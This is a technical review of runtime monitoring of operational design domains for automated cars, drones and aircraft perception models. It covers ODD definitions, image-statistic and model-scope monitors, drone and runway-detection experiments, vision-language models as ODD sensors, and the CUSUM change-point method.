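# Runtime monitoring of operational design domain boundaries using temporal scene analysis

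## What it means to leave the validated conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which developers designed an automated system, or one machine-learned component inside it. These conditions may include weather, place, time of day, speed, traffic or the state of a sensor. Developers test the system under these conditions, and the results support a claim of safety only within them. Runtime monitoring of the ODD means checking whether the conditions still hold while the system is running. Most research on it comes from road vehicles and aviation.

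Suppose a self-driving car was designed and tested for motorway driving in visibility of at least 150 metres (all figures for this car are illustrative). At noon visibility is 400 metres, but fog thickens over the next few minutes, and the car exits its ODD at the moment visibility drops below 150 metres. The exit need not cause any event in the car. The camera keeps delivering images, the neural network that finds other vehicles keeps drawing boxes around them, and the car may drive on without trouble for some time. But the evidence that it drives safely no longer applies. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) write in *Setting AI in context* that no level of safety is guaranteed outside the ODD.

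An ODD monitor is a component that estimates during operation whether conditions are inside the ODD and raises an alarm when they are not. The detection delay is the time from the exit to the alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, which may be a handover to a person, a switch to a simpler controller or a controlled stop. The latency budget is the time from the exit to the last moment at which starting the fallback can still prevent harm. False alarms can also create hazards, for example when a car stops on a motorway in 300 metres of visibility because its monitor mistook spray for fog.

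### Who draws the boundary, and around what

For road vehicles, the usual starting point is SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes its definition of the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or a single feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include, among other conditions, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Level 0 has no automation and therefore no ODD, Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, and Level 5 has an unlimited one.

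Shakeri's example has three conditions: the system may operate on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition compares one attribute (road type, presence of pedestrians, speed) with a permitted value, and each attribute takes its value at a particular time and place. Conditions in this form can be true at one moment and false at the next, as runtime monitoring requires. Shakeri also stresses that an ODD is specific to one vehicle system, so fitting a different camera changes the ODD even if the roads and weather stay the same.

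So the boundary is partly a design decision, and practitioners do not agree on how to set it. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people at suppliers, car makers, a research company and a transport authority. All accepted the SAE definition, and all complained that an ODD has no standard format. One described deriving the ODD from a use case. Another started with an initial ODD, derived use cases from it, and then adjusted both until they matched. A majority also wanted a description of the zone beyond the ODD in which performance drops but the system is still safe, which is a reason not to treat every ODD exit as an accident in progress.

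The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE definition for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper (2024). Its ODD applies to an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the learned model. The ODD is a set of operating parameters, each with a range of permitted values and a distribution describing how often those values should occur, together with the dependencies between parameters. A dependency makes the range of one parameter vary with the value of another. For example, the car in the fog might need 300 metres of visibility at 130 km/h but only 150 metres at 60 km/h. With 200 metres of visibility, it is then inside the ODD at 60 km/h and outside it at 130 km/h, although 200 metres and 130 km/h are each acceptable in other combinations.

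EASA distinguishes this ODD from the operational domain, which covers the conditions for which developers designed the whole AI-based system. The ODD refines the operational domain to the level of detail a model needs. It may add parameters that mean nothing to a pilot, such as image brightness, contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges are often narrower, because the model performs well enough only in part of the operational domain. In rare cases, a range may be wider if that improves the model.

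*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) writes out both for one drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its machine learning component searched camera images for people on the landing site.

| Parameter | Operational domain (the drone) | ODD (the person detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
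| Velocity | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The detector's limits are based on the available training data and engineering judgement. A person fills fewer pixels at higher altitude, and the image may blur at higher speed. At 70 metres, the drone is flying as its designers intended, but its person detector is working outside its ODD. The detector is also outside its ODD below 20 metres, including on every take-off and landing. A component can therefore leave its ODD during a normal flight, and this matters if the rest of the system still relies on its output.

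Sources define these terms differently. Shakeri uses "operational domain" for the physical surroundings in which vehicles move, whether or not a particular system can cope with them. EASA uses the same term for a design limit. The SAE's ODD, which belongs to a driving system or feature, is therefore closer to EASA's operational domain than to EASA's ODD. EASA's two levels are more useful for monitoring because they allow for the drone at 70 metres, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define either one. EASA (2026) has since released a third issue of the concept paper for consultation, extending it to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present.

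### Outside the ODD, unlike the training data, or wrong

People often confuse three questions: whether the conditions are outside the ODD, whether the input is unlike the model's training data, and whether a particular model will be wrong on that input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion to separate research communities, each of which built monitors for its own question.

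An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a night-time image is out-of-distribution for a model trained on daylight images. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a model is correct, so two models with the same training data can have different scopes. Dario and colleagues describe the model scope as purely theoretical, because determining it would require knowing the correct output for every possible input. These outputs are not known during operation.

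A traffic-sign detector shows how the answers come apart. The example is from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Suppose the detector belongs to a car for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but it appears in so few training images that the model may not have learned it.
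- Another European sign is inside the ODD and present in the training data, and the model still gets it wrong, because the settings that produced the best overall score left a gap at that sign.

A check of the car's location against a map of Europe would catch a drive in China and neither of the other two problems.

An input can also be outside the ODD but typical of the training data. Dario and colleagues worked on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD included a cone of permitted positions and attitudes along the approach. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set fell inside that cone, and they removed the rest before training. If they had kept those images, the model might well have found the runway in similar images from outside the cone, even though these would have been outside the ODD.

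A model can be right outside the ODD and wrong inside it, so an ODD monitor cannot catch every wrong output and will sometimes interrupt a system that was working. Monitoring the ODD is still useful because its limits are explicit and engineers can review them. A monitor can often check those limits before the model has processed anything, using instruments that do not depend on the model, such as satellite positioning. Developers also need to know when the system has left the ODD because their test evidence gives them no basis for claiming that its outputs there will be correct, even if some are.

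A system can also be outside its ODD without setting off the monitor. Dario and colleagues' written ODD required clear daylight and excluded fog, but the records that came with their images held only the aircraft's position and attitude, so their ODD monitor checked only those. When they added artificial fog to test images, the records stayed the same and the monitor could not detect it. In other cases, the ODD itself lacks the relevant limit. EASA calls data a "novelty" if it satisfies every parameter of the ODD but a better description, with at least one more parameter, would have excluded it. If the car's ODD covers visibility, rain and speed but not the state of the road markings, then a road that has lost its markings under wet leaves is a novelty. Checking the listed parameters will not detect it, but comparing the image with the training data might, which is a good reason to run both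 kinds of monitor.

Published work separates these terms less clearly. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly to cover outliers, novelties and departures from the ODD. Dario and colleagues reserve it for inputs inside the ODD that are unlike the training data, and they classify any method that uses the model's internal values or outputs as a check on model scope. A detector called "out-of-distribution" may therefore address any of the three questions.

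### Scenes, scenarios and the use of time

A scene is the state of the surroundings and the system at one moment. For the car in the fog, one scene might be visibility of 170 metres, a speed of 100 km/h, a wet road and a lorry 80 metres ahead. A scenario is a sequence of scenes that shows how a situation develops, such as the two minutes in which the car drives into the fog bank. Temporal scene analysis means analysing a scenario through its successive scenes and the transitions between them. The name comes from *Towards the Monitoring of Operational Design Domains using Temporal Scene Analysis* (Anilkumar Girija, Christensen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that proposes the method for predicting ODD exits in aircraft collision avoidance.

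The simplest monitor would check each image by itself, but a splash on the lens or a flash of low sun can make a single image look like dense fog. At ten images per second, the car takes 36,000 images an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise an average of 36 false alarms per hour of clear weather. Few drivers would tolerate that many. Real fog, unlike a brief splash or flash, also appears in the images that follow.

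Some limits can only be checked over a series of scenes, even with a perfect sensor. A developer may allow the car to drive without visible lane markings for at most three seconds, or may limit how fast visibility can fall. The same is true, less obviously, of the distributions in EASA's definition. If the developers assumed that tunnels would make up a small share of driving, an hour spent almost entirely in tunnels departs from the ODD even though every brightness reading is within range. Hodge and colleagues point out more generally that trends within sets of samples, as well as individual samples, can indicate that a system is operating outside its domain.

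The strongest reason for following the scene is that fallbacks take time. If visibility falls by 2 metres per second and a handover to the driver takes 10 seconds, an alarm at the ODD limit of 150 metres gives the driver control at 130 metres, after 10 seconds outside the ODD. With an alarm at 170 metres, the handover finishes just as visibility reaches the limit. But 170 metres is still inside the ODD, and the monitor needs earlier readings to tell whether the fog is thickening, steady or lifting. An early warning can still be wrong, because the fog may lift and make the handover unnecessary.

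### From sensor to fallback

Sensors measure the surroundings and the system itself, and software turns the measurements into estimates of the ODD parameters, such as visibility in metres. The monitor compares these estimates with the limits, over one scene or many, and decides whether to raise an alarm. The alarm triggers the fallback. Guidance from the University of York describes the same sequence for road vehicles, in which the vehicle detects that its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition".

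Aviation has a standard architecture for the last two links. In ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice for runtime assurance, a safety monitor watches the outputs of a complex function that developers could not fully verify in advance. If the outputs cross a preset threshold, a switch passes control to a recovery function. Torens and colleagues extended the monitoring from outputs to inputs. This helps with the person detector, which should output that nobody is there when the landing site is empty but may give the same output when fog hides a person. A check on the output would miss this, but a check on the conditions might detect the fog.

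Every link also takes time. If the car becomes dangerous 13 seconds after the ODD exit and the handover takes 10, the latency budget is 3 seconds. If the sensor and its software take half a second to produce an estimate, and the monitor waits 2 seconds to confirm the fog, half a second is left.

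## Writing measurable limits and checking single moments

Someone must turn the written ODD into comparisons that a computer can make before the chain from sensor to fallback can start. Shakeri distinguishes the ODD, which may contain infinitely many combinations of conditions, from the ODD specification, a finite list of statements that defines it. Conditions are inside the ODD when every statement is true.

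Writing a limit as a formula can change it. The wording of Shakeri's example permits speeds up to 60 km/h, but the formula is "speed < 60 km/h". The formula therefore puts a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h outside the ODD, although the wording allows that speed.

### From a sentence to a signal

The DLR drone's person detector is limited to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of straight down. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues put these limits into a structured text file and wrote a program that translates the file into a monitor. For altitude, the file also includes warning bounds at 25 and 45 metres. The program turns each of the four altitude values into a trigger that fires when the measured altitude crosses it.

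The team had to match each ODD parameter to a recorded signal by hand. The ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, but the autopilot logged it in millimetres above sea level. In the finished monitor, the limits of 20 and 50 metres appear as 200 and 230, because the local ground is about 180 metres above sea level. A mistake in that offset would shift both limits while the monitor kept running normally. A single offset also fails over sloping ground, so for the flight test Torens and colleagues loaded a terrain map and subtracted the ground height at the drone's current position.

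Signals can also have misleading names. One of the two log files that supplied the parameters recorded the attitude setpoint, which is the autopilot's target attitude. The drone's actual attitude may differ in a gust.

When no signal measures a condition directly, developers need a stand-in. One language for writing ODDs has a DETERMINE statement for this purpose. In its standard example, "light rain" holds when the droplet size is below one value and the rain rate is below another. The drone relied on simpler stand-ins. Its camera was fixed to the airframe, so the monitor calculated the camera angle from the drone's pitch and roll. A geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, stood in for the image background. The area inside the fence was plain airfield, while the area outside had trees, streets, cars and houses, which make people harder to pick out.

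Every stand-in depends on an assumption. For example, the camera angle is right only while the mount is straight, and a lorry parked inside the fence means the background is no longer plain. The written ODD should include these assumptions, because the monitor cannot detect when they fail.

Other conditions are easy to write down but hard to sense. Torens, Gupta and colleagues mention cobblestones, which a sensor might not distinguish from concrete. They conclude that if no suitable sensor exists, or if the sensor fails, nobody can establish whether the system is inside its ODD and that the machine-learned component cannot be used safely. A monitor therefore needs to report "unknown" as well as "inside" and "outside", and the safe choice is to treat "unknown" as "outside".

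### Choosing parameters and allowing for their combinations

The DLR team relied on training data and engineering judgement, but other developers start from possible accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) traces hazards back through chains of causes to the conditions that contribute to them, and then refines the limits. One resulting rule combines three parameters: vehicle lighting of at most 60.48, fog of at most 4828.34 and a sun angle of at most 0.19. Treating the conditions together is an advantage, but an engineer reviewing the rule would struggle to explain why the fog limit should be 4828.34 rather than 4,800 or 5,000.

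Separate ranges don't capture dependencies between parameters. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather. The drone's limits leave out a dependency between speed and altitude. For a camera pointing straight down, the speed at which the ground moves across the image is proportional to the drone's speed divided by its altitude. At 10 m/s, the ground moves across the image 2.5 times as fast at 20 metres as at 50 metres, so blur is more likely at the lower altitude, yet both combinations are inside the ODD. None of the test flights inside the ODD went faster than 5 m/s, so flying at 10 m/s and 20 metres produces twice the image motion of anything they covered.

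One remedy is to derive the region from recorded data. The obvious method is to draw a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. But if the data form a ring or a crescent, the hull also includes the empty space in the middle, where nobody has tested anything. Christensen and colleagues instead surround each recorded state with a bell-shaped "affinity" that is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the affinities with the formula

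α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and count a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded states each contribute 0.6, for instance, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

A test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system removed a region from the recorded data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that region. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had points from the region as counterexamples. However, its boundary was very cautious. With all 622,110 recorded states and a threshold set to exclude about 10% of similar data, the method recognised only 59% of the validation points inside the known ODD, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it. The method also places dangerous conditions inside the ODD if they appear unlabelled in the recordings, because it bases the boundary on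 where the system has been, not on where it is safe.

### Flying the drone inside and outside its limits

Torens and colleagues tested the person detector in October 2022 at Cochstedt airport in Germany, with mannequins in place of people. The drone flew the same waypoints twelve times. Some flights were inside the ODD, for example at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down. Others were at 10 or 80 metres, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45°. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team selected 587 at random and marked the mannequins in them by hand, 684 in total.

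The detector draws a box around each person it finds. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins it found. Over all the labelled images, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.51. For the images inside the ODD alone, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

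This is good evidence that the ODD separates conditions in which the detector works from conditions in which it often fails, but weaker evidence for the exact limits. Three flights were at 20 metres or just below, but at the other limits the tests jumped from 40 to 80 metres, from 5 to 15 m/s and from 0° to 45°. The detector might start to fail at 45 metres or at 75, and we can't tell which from the combined figures. Even inside the ODD it missed about one mannequin in eight, although a hovering drone would have more than one chance to detect each one. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot. It warned the pilot, who decided whether to abort, so the test did not cover an automatic fallback.

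### Four numbers for an image

The twelfth flight satisfied every limit on altitude, speed and camera angle, but the team had stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Only the images could reveal this fault. After interviewing experts on machine perception, the team had chosen four statistics to compute from each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness** is the average value of all pixels after conversion to greyscale. It is very low in underexposed images and very high in overexposed ones.
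- **Saturation** is the average strength of colour, which haze reduces.
- **Entropy** stands in for contrast, which has no standard measure. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. An image in a single shade of grey scores 0.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. A Laplace filter, which responds to sudden changes in brightness, gives each pixel a score, and those scoring at least 25 out of 255 count as edges.

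Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same with and without the tape. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any cutoff between those values would have separated the two sets.

This is because the other three statistics do not depend on where pixels are. Randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy, which depend only on how many pixels have each value. Tape blends every pixel with its neighbours, which changes the overall mix of values only a little but removes the sharp steps that the edge measure counts. Perfect separation on one airfield with one kind of blur does not show how well the measure works elsewhere, since a sharp photograph of smooth concrete may also contain few edges.

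A monitor can check the statistics against fixed limits to reject images that are too dark or too blurred for any model, or compare them with the training data to reject images that are unusual for the particular model in use. For the comparison, Torens and colleagues computed each statistic for every training image, fitted a smooth curve to the results and set a cutoff where too few training images remained to justify trusting the detector.

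Checking the statistics one by one can miss unusual combinations. If training images with many edges always have high entropy, an image with many edges and low entropy is unusual even if each value is common on its own. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the same problem for values inside a neural network. The usual solution, which the DLR team also adopted, is the Mahalanobis distance, which is large for images that break the usual pattern even when each value is ordinary. For an image with statistics x, the distance is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training images' statistics and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the statistics vary together.

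### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues reused the four statistics in their study of runway detection and compared them with two other monitors. Their written ODD required clear daylight, a position inside the approach cone, and a runway with distinctive markings that was fully visible in the image. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway. It allows a descent angle between 2.2° and 3.8° and up to 4° of sideways deviation, and it limits roll, pitch and yaw. The team trained its detector on the 64% of existing images that were inside the cone and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

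The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the cone. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected an image if any of its four statistics was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor checked values from the detector's last layer. During development, the team collected these values for all correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew the smallest box around each group. In use, the monitor rejected any detection whose values were outside every box.

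To score the monitors, the team used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, these measures compare expected outcomes:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model.
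- Availability cost is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

Developers can rarely compute the outcome of every prediction, so Dario and colleagues simplified by treating each image separately and counting the detector as wrong if it missed the runway or drew any false box. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected its output. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted its output, so these two measures add up to the detector's error rate. Availability cost is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected its output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a driving monitor.

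The simplified version leaves out the relative severity of errors, which the general form can include. For example, overlooking a pedestrian in the road is worse than overlooking one on the pavement. It also leaves out the danger that a needless rejection can itself cause, and counts only the loss of availability.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong |
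|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but most of that drop comes from rejecting 41% of all images. The detector was wrong on 20% of all images and still wrong on about 18% of those that all three monitors accepted. A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were right 22% and 21% of the time. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

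Dario and colleagues interpret the same table as showing that the monitors complement each other, since their joint safety gain (0.097) is close to the sum of their separate gains (0.127). The monitors do mostly catch different errors, but three monitors that caught errors independently of each other would have about the same joint gain. The team concludes that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

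This table alone is not a fair measure of the ODD monitor. The monitor's task was to reject images from outside the cone, and it did so without error because the records of the synthetic images gave the aircraft's exact position. (A real aircraft would have to rely on satellite positioning and motion sensors, which are less exact.) When the detector found the runway from outside the cone, the rejection counts against the monitor in the table, although it was correct under the ODD. More usefully, the results show that the cone had little to do with where this detector fails. Either the detector works well outside the cone, or the ODD omits the conditions that make it fail.

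### Fog, noise and other damage to the image

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the 2,212 test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect such damage, so they compared only the other two. A selection of the results:

| Damage to the images | Detector's error rate | Out-of-distribution monitor: residual hazard | Out-of-distribution monitor: availability cost | Model-scope monitor: residual hazard | Model-scope monitor: availability cost |
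|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Dense fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Strong brightening | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with strong brightening or strong noise. On noisy images, the detector was wrong on 82%, but the model-scope monitor caught errors on less than 5%. That monitor relies on values from inside the detector, which noise also disturbs.

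The four statistics worked worst on frosted blur. At medium severity, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of the images, and the detector was right on most of those. Random rejection at the same rate would have caught slightly more errors. A monitor that detects tape on a lens may therefore miss a different kind of blur, so developers need to test the monitor on each fault they expect.

In dense fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept rejecting images that the detector gets right because damaged images are rare. A better justification in this case is that the written ODD excludes fog, so all of these rejections were correct. In effect, the image statistics replaced the missing weather sensor. This worked well in dense fog but poorly in light fog, where the monitor accepted 60% of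 the images.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers disagree about how to score monitors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute, partly because "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. All the brightened images differ from the training data to some degree, but the definition of "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify the step at which they begin to qualify.

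Guérin and colleagues' main reason is that unfamiliar inputs are not the same as inputs the network gets wrong, even when the boundary of what counts as familiar is fixed. The monitor therefore discards correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs and lets through errors on familiar ones. To measure the effect, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they had assembled the test data and knew where each image came from. They paired three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets each and used two networks, giving 54 cases. The unfamiliar sets contained objects of unknown classes, damaged images, or images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

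The perfect detector did best with unknown classes, where every network output is wrong. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and missed more with damaged or manipulated images. The six real monitors tested also ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting errors.

The 7% figure probably makes a perfect detector look more useful than it would be in service, because these test sets contained a great many unfamiliar images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a model gets all of those wrong along with 5% of the familiar ones. It then makes 595 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 100 of them, or 17%. The rarer unfamiliar inputs are in service, the smaller the share of errors such a detector can catch.

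*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual values inside the model or an unconfident prediction, not whether the input is unfamiliar. It also argues that some of the resulting mistakes are unavoidable. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at detecting a model's failures.

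The correct output is unknown during operation, so a monitor can detect errors only indirectly. Cheng and colleagues list the possible methods: using a second sensor, known physical laws, consistency over time, or signs inside the model that its decision is unsound. The model's own confidence is not a reliable sign that its output is correct. When they trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing, the networks labeled about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a stated probability above 95%. A check for unfamiliar inputs is useful in such cases, as the noise results for the runway detector also show.

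Guérin, Delmas and their co-author Guiochet also worked on the runway study, which recommends using all three kinds of monitor in sequence. The two positions are compatible because the 2022 paper is about how to score a monitor. It proposes counting how many of the model's errors the monitor catches, whatever signals the monitor uses. The paper also slightly improves monitors that learn from training data by leaving out the training images that the model gets wrong. In its tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no change in precision, and the runway study adopted the method.

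Counting model errors is not enough to evaluate an ODD monitor, because an ODD exit can happen while every output is still correct. Developers also need to know how reliably the monitor recognises an ODD exit and, separately, how much risk they avoid by acting on its alarms. The runway figures show that the risk avoided can be small even when recognition is perfect.

### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

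A person can see many ODD conditions that no instrument measures, such as worn lane markings, a damaged road surface or a sign that is hard to read. Training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can recognise such conditions without any training for the task.

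The team collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts. The concepts were 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", which are features of the surroundings that can cause trouble, such as reduced legibility of signs. Most concepts came from the ISO 34503 standard for describing ODDs. The team left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already handle them. Each photograph had one label, for its most prominent concept, and the model succeeded if that label was among its answers.

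The wording of the request made a large difference. With a plain list of all the concepts, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 40% of the labels. Splitting the task among five "experts", each with its own part of the list, raised this recall to 59%. Adding instructions to reason step by step from visible evidence raised it to 73%, but the instructions then took up more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per photograph. Other changes lowered recall. When the model first had to name the type of road and then choose only from concepts that fit it, recall fell to 22%, apparently because a mistake at the first step ruled out the right answer at the second. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 36%.

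The team then gave the best set of instructions to four models:

| Recall by category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 72% | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Scenery | 75% | 74% | 68% | 51% |
| Signs | 72% | 74% | 67% | 57% |
| Trigger conditions | 72% | 69% | 65% | 26% |
| Weather | 69% | 72% | 77% | 32% |
| All concepts | 73% | 72% | 67% | 45% |

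Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and small areas of damage, and Molmo did poorly on lane counts, damage and bad weather. The smaller differences mean little. With only 120 weather photographs, Maverick's lead over GPT-4o on weather amounts to about six pictures. The team also chose the instructions by testing GPT-4o on the same photographs, which may favour it slightly. All four models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

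A more serious problem is that the test measures only recall. Each photograph has one label even if it shows several concepts, so the team could not tell whether a model's other answers were wrong. A model that answered every question with all 232 concepts would score a perfect 1.0. On the road, each false answer could set off a needless fallback. To measure precision, Ünal and colleagues used Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes with more complete labels. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 82% of its answers were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its answers were correct. These scores are higher mainly because the categories are broader and more familiar, such as roads, buildings and standard signs. They do not show that the models can recognise the rarer conditions on which an ODD may depend.

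Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a vision-language model to serve as a vehicle's only ODD sensor. They see more promise in using one to check a route before a journey, when a person can correct its mistakes. Their photographs were mostly taken in daylight and chosen to show each concept clearly, but images from a moving car's camera are often less clear. Because each photograph stands alone, the test cannot show whether a model that misses a faded lane marking in one image would find it in the next or keep missing it along the whole road.

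## Combining evidence from successive frames

A monitor that evaluates each image separately doesn't use evidence from earlier ones. Ten slightly hazy images in a row can be strong evidence of fog, even if each one could easily have come from a clear day. Statisticians developed methods to add up such evidence for quality control in factories, and engineers now use them in radar, navigation and many other fields. The general problem is called change-point detection.

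The monitor first reduces each frame to a score, such as one of the image statistics from the runway study, the distance between the image and the training data, or the error of a forecast. While conditions are inside the ODD, the scores follow one probability distribution, f₀. From some unknown frame onwards they follow another, f₁. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after that frame and seldom before it.

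Treating an ODD exit as a change-point assumes that the exit changes the score and that little else does. Both assumptions can fail. Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred camera or a worn mount that vibrates can also shift the data. A change in the score alone does not show what caused it. If an exit leaves the score unchanged, as with the artificial fog that did not appear in the runway study's position records, the monitor cannot detect it however many frames it combines.

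### The CUSUM recursion

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. For each new score x, the monitor computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)). This is positive if the score is more likely outside the ODD than inside, and negative if it is less likely. The monitor then updates a running total W, which starts at 0:

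Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose, as an illustration, that scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and that their mean is 0 inside the ODD and 1 outside. The log-likelihood ratio then simplifies to x − 0.5. Five frames might go as follows:

| Frame | Score x | x − 0.5 | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
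| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The total needs the floor at zero because each frame inside the ODD lowers it by 0.5 on average. Without the floor, an hour of clear road at ten frames per second would take the total to about −18,000, and fog would have to cancel all of that before it could trigger an alarm. With the floor, the total stays near zero until the vehicle leaves the ODD, then climbs by an average of 0.5 per frame.

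That average climb is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It is the mean of ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) when the scores come from f₁, and it measures how much evidence of the change each frame supplies. For two normal distributions with variance 1, D is half the square of the difference between their means, so halving the difference reduces the evidence per frame to a quarter.

### Lorden's criterion and the delay formula

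The threshold b sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated run in which the mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 samples, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at sample 112.

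To compare methods fairly, one needs a definition of a good balance. The most widely used one comes from the American statistician Gary Lorden, whose work Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) review in *Beyond boundaries*. Let T be the frame of the alarm and ν the last frame before the change. Lorden's criterion, published in 1971, is to

minimise sup over ν of ess sup E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, xᵥ], subject to E[T] ≥ γ when no change ever happens.

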